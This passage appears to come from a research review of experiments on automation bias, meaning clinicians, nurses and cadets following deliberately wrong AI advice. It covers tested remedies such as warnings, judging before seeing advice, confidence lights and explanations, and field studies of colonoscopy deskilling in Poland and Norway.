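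The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with partly wrong advice.

The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the average also covers three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the drop may have been even larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

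But the control group had correct advice, so the 14-point gap also includes help that the other group missed. Under the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a larger gap in scores would count as a sign of stronger automation bias. That inference is unsafe because a model that helped physicians greatly when it was right would produce a gap even if they ignored all its errors.

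The same group had already compared physicians with and without access to a language model in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Of the 58 trained physicians who completed the trial, those with the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

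Physicians whose advice was wrong in half the cases averaged 73.3% in the later trial, while physicians with no model averaged 42.6% in the earlier one. This does not prove that half-wrong advice is better than none, because the two trials recruited separately. The later trial may also have used easier cases or presented the advice more conveniently, since its physicians with sound advice scored 13.5 points more than those who used the model in the earlier trial. The later trial needed its own group without AI, because it showed that errors made the model less useful to these physicians, but not that the flawed model left them worse off than they would have been on their own.

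The large benefit in Pakistan also contrasts with the negligible one in the US trial of GPT-4 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Training may explain the difference, or the Pakistani physicians may have had more to gain because they scored much lower without the model. The Pakistani trial can't separate these explanations, because all its participants had taken the course.

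The wrong-advice trial has the same weakness. Sánchez points out that all its physicians were trained, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but it cannot show whether training reduced it. In one of several attempts to reduce over-reliance directly, the group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial may have measured the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias. A doctor would also do worse after reading a confident but mistaken note from a specialist.

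To settle the question, researchers would need to give another group the same wrong advice, word for word, but attribute it to a human expert. If physicians follow it less often, the AI label itself is making them more credulous. If they follow it equally often, the problem is how physicians respond to advice in general. A group given no advice would show how much harm the wrong advice does under either label.

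Sánchez cites one such experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount. This supports the objection. However, using identical wording removes one way in which AI might differ from a human adviser. A language model writes fluently and confidently about everything, whereas a colleague who is guessing may sound unsure, and the experiment can't measure the effect of that difference.

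The objection affects how doctors should be trained more than it affects the harm to patients. If doctors give too much weight to advice from any source, practice in checking all kinds of advice would be more useful than a course on the peculiarities of language models, which would miss much of the problem. Wrong advice from AI could still do more harm in total, because a colleague advises on a few difficult cases, while a hospital may use the same software for every patient and repeat the same mistake on every ward.

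It is also hard to say when following advice becomes a bias. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were accurate, so following the computer against a gauge was clearly a mistake. A physician with an ambiguous case may be sensible to defer to a model that usually scores higher than physicians do, but doing so will sometimes lead to an error. We can't determine from the error counts in the Qazi trial whether the physicians were careless.

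### Nurses and a misleading prediction

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that compared AI advice with no advice. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. They then rated how concerned they were about the patient, and they performed well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who were not.

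Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of more than 100% presumably means they worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants who saw a misleading prediction got these cases wrong too, although in principle a human check is ideal when the person and the machine have different weaknesses. The annotations hardly helped, even when they highlighted data that did not support the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

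If every prediction were either the best or the worst kind, participants would gain from the AI on average as long as fewer than about 36% were the worst kind. Few developers would release a tool that exceeded that share. But Morey and colleagues warn against judging a tool by its average effect, because frequent small benefits can offset a rare catastrophe in the average. They recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each kind of case separately.

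This experiment is much larger than most, but the participants were mainly undergraduates. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis, and say that in their wider work neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to test that claim well.

Other small studies do find that expertise matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). The residents read descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied medical students who had not yet started clinical work. Those with the weakest diagnoses gained most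 from AI, but students did not seem able to tell when it was helping or harming them.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all these experiments, people had to spot an error from the case in front of them. Doctors in practice also see what happens to their patients, so they might gradually learn that a tool is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with physicians.

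In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it.

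The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was nearly correct for the "low" group (51), where the AI's advice was pessimistic, but too high for the "high" group (69.5), where it was optimistic.

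The error is hard to detect partly because a physician who acts on the labels produces misleading evidence. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover but only about 14 of the 30 "low" ones, so the labels would look accurate to anyone who counted recoveries. To detect the error, the physician had to compare treated patients with other treated patients, and untreated patients with other untreated ones. That would be much harder in an ordinary clinic, where patients differ in many other ways and may take months to recover.

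In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the correct answer was zero. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the AI doesn't explain all of that error. The labels plausibly added the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups.

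Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, in an experiment that did not emphasise that the labels came from AI. This further supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since a label may mislead people whoever wrote it. The experiments with physicians did not include a group that saw a human expert's labels or a group that saw no labels. The researchers also accept that deferring to a classification system may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. That could justify the physicians' early treatment decisions, but it is a weaker justification for their ratings after 60 patients.

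In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was significantly affected how often they gave the drug. An employer could therefore learn little about how vulnerable its staff are to wrong advice by asking whether they trust the software.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report a more encouraging result about professional training than the evidence so far. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

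Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. The main analysis used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the answer.

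The public changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 9.0% of these trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. When the researchers analyzed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets would follow it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to how often the public in this sample changed theirs.

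Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are plausible. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, which is barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

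The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct AI advice. They rejected it in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Both groups lost far more correct answers by ignoring the AI than by following it. The study's design may partly explain this, since everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice and had to admit a mistake to change it. People might also have kept their answers more out of confidence in them than distrust of the AI. Either way, training that reduces one kind of error can leave the other unchanged.

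The source of the advice mattered little here too. The public changed their answers slightly more often when the advice came from the AI than when it came from the human analyst, and the difference was even smaller among the cadets. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Does the pair beat the AI alone?

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether human review helps overall, because that depends on how often the real tool is wrong. Reviews that pool studies of people, AI and the two together give better evidence. The best known, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that combining people and AI improved results when the people were more accurate than the AI. According to Medical Economics, adding a person to check a more accurate AI made results significantly worse than using the AI alone.

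Vinas and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI do better together than either does alone, but they leave out the second half of the result. An even less favourable 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found, according to Medical Economics, that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone, and no better than whichever of the two was stronger.

The break-even condition predicts this pattern, because a reviewer who often disagrees with a more accurate system will be wrong in most of those disagreements. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that the aversion is strongest in highly trained experts, including physicians. Physicians who can't tell good advice from bad may therefore follow an AI's errors in one experiment and reject its correct advice in another.

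These reviews do not show that a hospital should remove the doctor. In many experiments, the AI works from a written case summary, which in a clinic someone must first produce by questioning and examining the patient. The reviews also average over many tools and tasks. Even if a doctor working with AI does worse on average than the AI alone, the pair may still catch the few errors that would kill someone.

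### Applying the results to real work

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Group or condition without AI | Same advice from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | 12 of 100 events | Yes | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | No | No |
| Morey and colleagues | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Varied by case | Yes | No |
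| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians in two experiments | Meaningless labels throughout | No | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Random | First answer only | Yes |

AI error rates of 30% or 50% are useful to researchers, who would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few mistakes, but such high rates make the total harm look much larger than it would be in practice. The inexperienced radiologists were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, that gap produces about 180 extra misread mammograms per 1,000. If 2% were wrong and the gap stayed the same, it would produce about 12.

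The gap might change when errors are rarer, though. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become suspicious, but one who sees a single error in a month of good advice may not. Experiments with high error rates could therefore overstate the total harm while understating how likely people are to miss each error.

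No patient was at risk in any of these experiments, and it is hard to know which way that biases the results. Physicians may take more care with a real patient than with an imaginary one on a survey website, but in a clinic they also face interruptions, fatigue and a full waiting room. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a further experiment in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their unaided baseline. An accompanying editorial argued that time pressure would probably make such errors worse in practice.

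Most of the tools were simulations, and the real ones are now outdated. GPT-4o, which advised the physicians in Pakistan, is well behind current models. A newer model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to catch, but they would also have more reason to trust it. Researchers wrote the errors in the Qazi trial, and a stronger model's own mistakes may be subtler. A hospital that wants to know how many errors its staff would catch could test them on a mix of correct advice and real mistakes from its current tool. It should also have staff judge comparable cases without the tool, which two of the three best-known medical experiments in the table did not do.

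## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

A good remedy for over-reliance helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, rather than just making them more suspicious of all AI advice. A trial can separate these effects only if it reports how people responded to correct and incorrect advice separately. Few trials also include a group working without AI.

### Training and warnings

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind most training, that people follow wrong advice because they don't know how the system fails. A nurse could know that an alarm misses some patients and still be busy at another bed when it misses one. The review also found automation bias in teams, so adding a second reader won't necessarily prevent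 it.

Experiments can show only that particular courses failed, so they do not establish the review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. Letting trainees see software fail had already looked more promising in a 2008 laboratory experiment, in which 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the software fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the researchers did not expect such training to remove the risk completely.

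Newer studies have mostly tested courses and lectures instead. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Hayden and colleagues gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped. All the students had the lecture, so we don't know how many the chatbot would have misled without it.

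A warning is much easier to provide than a course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light. The students then classified more samples without the AI.

| What students read about the AI | Errors on 40/60 samples with the AI | Errors on 40/60 samples without it |
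|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who read that 20% of an AI's recommendations were wrong followed its errors less often than students who read no message, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error over accuracy, but the difference between those two wordings was not statistically significant. The students who read no message followed the AI's errors most often, although they later estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. They seem to have noticed that it made mistakes without working out which ones.

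The warnings did not make students less accurate on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But those samples were so easy that few students got them wrong, so the experiment had little chance of detecting whether the warnings led students to reject correct labels. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. In a third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

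### Judging before seeing the advice

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is meant to keep that judgement independent and give them something to compare the advice with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether this helps people cope with a malfunctioning AI.

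The study's 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

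Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Making their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Over the whole experiment, the groups did about equally well.

Among the people who judged first, the accuracy of their first answers about murmurs remained stable throughout. From the second block onwards, it was higher than the accuracy that participants achieved with the AI, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers after seeing its advice. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves when the AI disagreed,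 but the experiment can't test this because everyone saw the figure.

Only six participants (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong advice. Participants' first answers remained stable, which suggests that the mismatch did not make the sounds much harder to judge. The last block was also unrealistic because the AI was always wrong on a question with two possible answers, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by reversing its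 advice.

In one experiment, making their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation did make trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainees at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. Those given AI advice received six recommendations that matched the answers of an expert panel and six misleading ones. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

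When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who judged first chose the right plan and reason in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading recommendation completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the advice-first group. In these cases, trainees who judged first did not differ significantly from a third group that worked without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than that group.

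With correct advice, the two AI groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. Judging first therefore seems to have lowered scores only slightly, but the confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points. A loss like that might come from reluctance to change an answer.

Differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. A trainee teacher who disagreed with the AI could reread the scenario and ask whose reason fitted the evidence better. Someone who disagreed about a heart sound could only replay a faint noise and wonder whether they had heard it properly. The heart-sound participants had also read that the AI was highly accurate and then seen it perform well, whereas Yan's trainees had no such assurance and received both good and bad advice. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time. Chance may also have contributed, because Schlicker and colleagues had 24 people in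 each group and Yan had more than 70.

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers in Milan led by Filippo Pesapane shifted 30% of an AI's suggested mammogram categories by one step. The six breast radiologists in the study followed these altered suggestions about as often whether they saw them before or after making their own judgement.

| Experiment | Measure under wrong advice | AI first | Judgement first |
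|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Correct classifications in the last block | 65% | 52% |
| Yan | Correct plan and reason | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| AuntMinnieEurope on the Milan study | Wrong suggestions followed | 36.1% | 33.9% |

Even if having people judge before they see the AI's answer does not reliably prevent errors, it produces a record of their unaided answers that could reveal a failing AI. Suppose people classify 80% of heart sounds correctly on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would agree with a 90% accurate AI on 74% of recordings, but with a 60% accurate AI on only 56%. Software could detect that drop even if nobody noticed it.

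### Warning lights for individual recommendations

General warnings don't help people decide which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, who could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

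One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating, which was the average confidence of three language models in that recommendation. Under the trial plan, registered under the same title and reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light would be red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

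Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the signals raised scores on those by about 15 points. Orange or red lights may also have made physicians doubt some sound advice, in which case the gain on the flawed cases was larger.

The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. The light may have produced the entire benefit. The figure may even have reduced the benefit, if physicians found it reassuring in the way Schlicker and colleagues suspect. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the figure and one with only the light.

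It is also unclear whether the physicians became better at judging advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red is still deferring to software. Showing a few lights in the wrong colour would test whether the physicians also judged the recommendations themselves. If the lights are accurate enough to follow, the hospital might do better to withhold recommendations that get a red light.

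The lights become dangerous when the rating models make the same mistake as the adviser. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. All three miss it in only 0.8% of cases if their failures are unrelated, but in 20% if they always fail on the same cases, which makes three models no better than one. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, two ratings of 95% and one of 60% average 83%, so the light is orange even though one rating is well below 80%. Physicians could find a mistake more persuasive when other models appear to have checked it.

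One of the three rating models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, which also supplied the advice. The trial probably understates the problem with a model rating its own advice, because the researchers planted the errors, which GPT-5.1 could well detect more easily than its own.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let people check the AI's reasoning as well as its answer. A heatmap, for example, shows which parts of a scan influenced the output, so a radiologist might reject a diagnosis of pneumonia if the heatmap highlighted a shoulder.

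The experiment in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7% also tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan gave 572 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, and published the results in JAMA in December 2023. AuntMinnieEurope reported that accuracy was 73% without AI. Accuracy was 63.9% when the biased model came with explanations, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased model alone. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, so they may not have realised what the explanations could reveal.

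In a 2024 report by the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Dr Yi described an experiment in which explanations that pointed to part of an image led doctors to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right. In a simulated task with uncrewed vehicles, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) found that making unreliable advice more transparent reduced disuse (rejecting good advice) but not misuse (accepting bad advice).

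*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared different kinds of explanation and found no significant improvement in reliance from visual ones. People who saw a display of the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence in each answer helped more, though this would presumably stop working if the AI were confident in its mistakes.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with AI explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but there was little room for improvement, since the doctors were right in 97.5% of cases with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one. They trusted highlighted text most, so a developer who chose a format based on doctors' trust could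 increase reliance without improving diagnosis. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped.

The Milan study reported a much better result. Heatmaps cut the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's advice first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they made their own judgment first. On mammograms with unaltered advice, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the AI.

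However, the participants read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, and the session with heatmaps came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The way the researchers created the errors could matter even more. They changed the category the AI suggested, but if they left its heatmap unchanged, the heatmap may have contradicted the false suggestion. When a real AI misreads a mammogram, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support the mistake. Repeating the study with the AI's own errors could test this.

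### AI that questions or criticises

Software can also make people examine their reasoning instead of giving them an answer to accept. In *Engaging with AI*, reflective questions from the AI significantly improved reliance. People followed the AI's suggestions more often when the suggestions were right and less often when they were wrong.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, customised GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with a physician's, and list the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The AI showed its analysis to 27 of them before they gave their own, and the other 43 gave theirs first.

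Physicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw the AI's output first, and 82% when they gave their own analysis first. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so there is no sign that adding physicians improved on its performance.

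The 75% comes from the initial answers of the physicians who judged first. They then saw the AI's analysis and had a second chance to think about the case, but no group had a second chance without AI. Yan partly controlled for this by asking the trainees without AI to reread each scenario before giving a final answer.

The trial is weak evidence about over-reliance because nobody deliberately gave the physicians wrong advice. The best clue comes from the physicians who judged each case before consulting the AI. After they consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Most of the falls were small, but nearly all the physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so some of those whose answers got worse had probably become more confident too.

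At least one physician did catch an error. The AI claimed that a patient had a fever, the physician pointed out that this was not in the case, and the AI corrected itself.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI to criticise an answer it has already seen. Everett and colleagues told the AI to disregard the physician's answer and produce an independent list of diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Having the physician judge first may keep the physician's judgement independent but make the AI's less so, and a physician who sees the AI agree may take this as confirmation.

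A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the patient's record before it receives the physician's answer. The physician would record a judgement without seeing the AI's, and the software would then compare the two. The physician and the AI would judge separately, but they could still rely on the same evidence.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

Participants in all these experiments knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Airports, by contrast, measure vigilance during ordinary work. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener flags it. The screener then learns that it was a test and can inspect the bag without the false image. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener, which real bombs are too rare to provide.

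A hospital could do something similar by adding old mammograms with known outcomes to the day's reading list, along with real mistakes its AI tool had made on them. This would be safer than falsifying the advice about a current patient, because a radiologist who missed the error would not harm anyone. The hospital would still need to keep the test results out of patients' records and tell its radiologists that it runs such tests.

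Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and the hospital adds 50 test cases, each containing an error. If she catches 30 of the errors, her detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The test could identify someone who catches only 20% of errors, but it could not reliably distinguish 60% from 50%. Pooling results from ten radiologists would narrow the margin to about 4 points.

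Testing can also change how people behave. If the tool is wrong on 1% of 5,000 mammograms, the test cases double the errors the radiologist sees in a year, from 50 to 100. This may keep her alert, but it could also make her more suspicious of the tool than its real error rate justifies. The hospital should therefore include old cases in which the tool was right. If the test cases look different, perhaps because they come from an older scanner, she may learn to recognise the tests without getting better at catching errors.

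Gan and Gan recommend testing the AI itself, which need not take many cases. With 20 heart recordings, the AI in the study by Schlicker and colleagues would have got about 18 right while it was 90% accurate, but about 12 once its accuracy fell to 60%. An AI that was still 90% accurate would score 12 or lower less than once in 1,000 tests. Such a test detects only faults that affect the recordings used, so detecting a problem with one ward's digital stethoscopes would require recordings from that ward.

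## Field studies of skill and overrides

Deskilling takes too long to observe in a laboratory session, so the evidence has to come from people who use automation at work for months or years. Researchers also need to measure how well those people perform with the automation off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers can measure the doctor's performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools for colonoscopy draw a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp.

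### A fall in detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival because the doctors were still getting used to it.

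The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. In procedures done without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 before the AI tool was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Workload could explain some of the drop in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier, more tired doctors may have found less. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may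 just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't tell whether the doctors were rushing.

The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger patients. But more of the later patients were men, which should have raised detection. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age into just two bands, so a 61-year-old and an 85-year-old counted as the same age. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to go without it.

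Detection on days with AI was 25.3%, no better than the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, although a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Heavier workloads or different patients may have lowered detection on every day of the second period, or the doctors' own searching may have weakened so much that the tool only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI in other procedures and may have become worse without it.

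Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's decline could easily be chance. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the women and the men, and it may also be chance, because there were only five women.

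It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

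| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool significantly helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain after the tool was gone, but this is mostly an illusion. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had found fewer polyps from the start. Splitting the group with the trial's own counts for each doctor gives a different picture:

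| Inexperienced endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four who did 420 of the last 476 procedures | 37.5% | 44.5% | 38.8% |
| The three who did the other 56 | 24.7% | 31.5% | 17.9% |

The four doctors who carried on ended with roughly the same rates they began with. The group's average rose mainly because the three doctors with lower rates did so few of the later procedures. A rate based on 56 procedures has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so those three may have lost skill or had a run of patients with few polyps.

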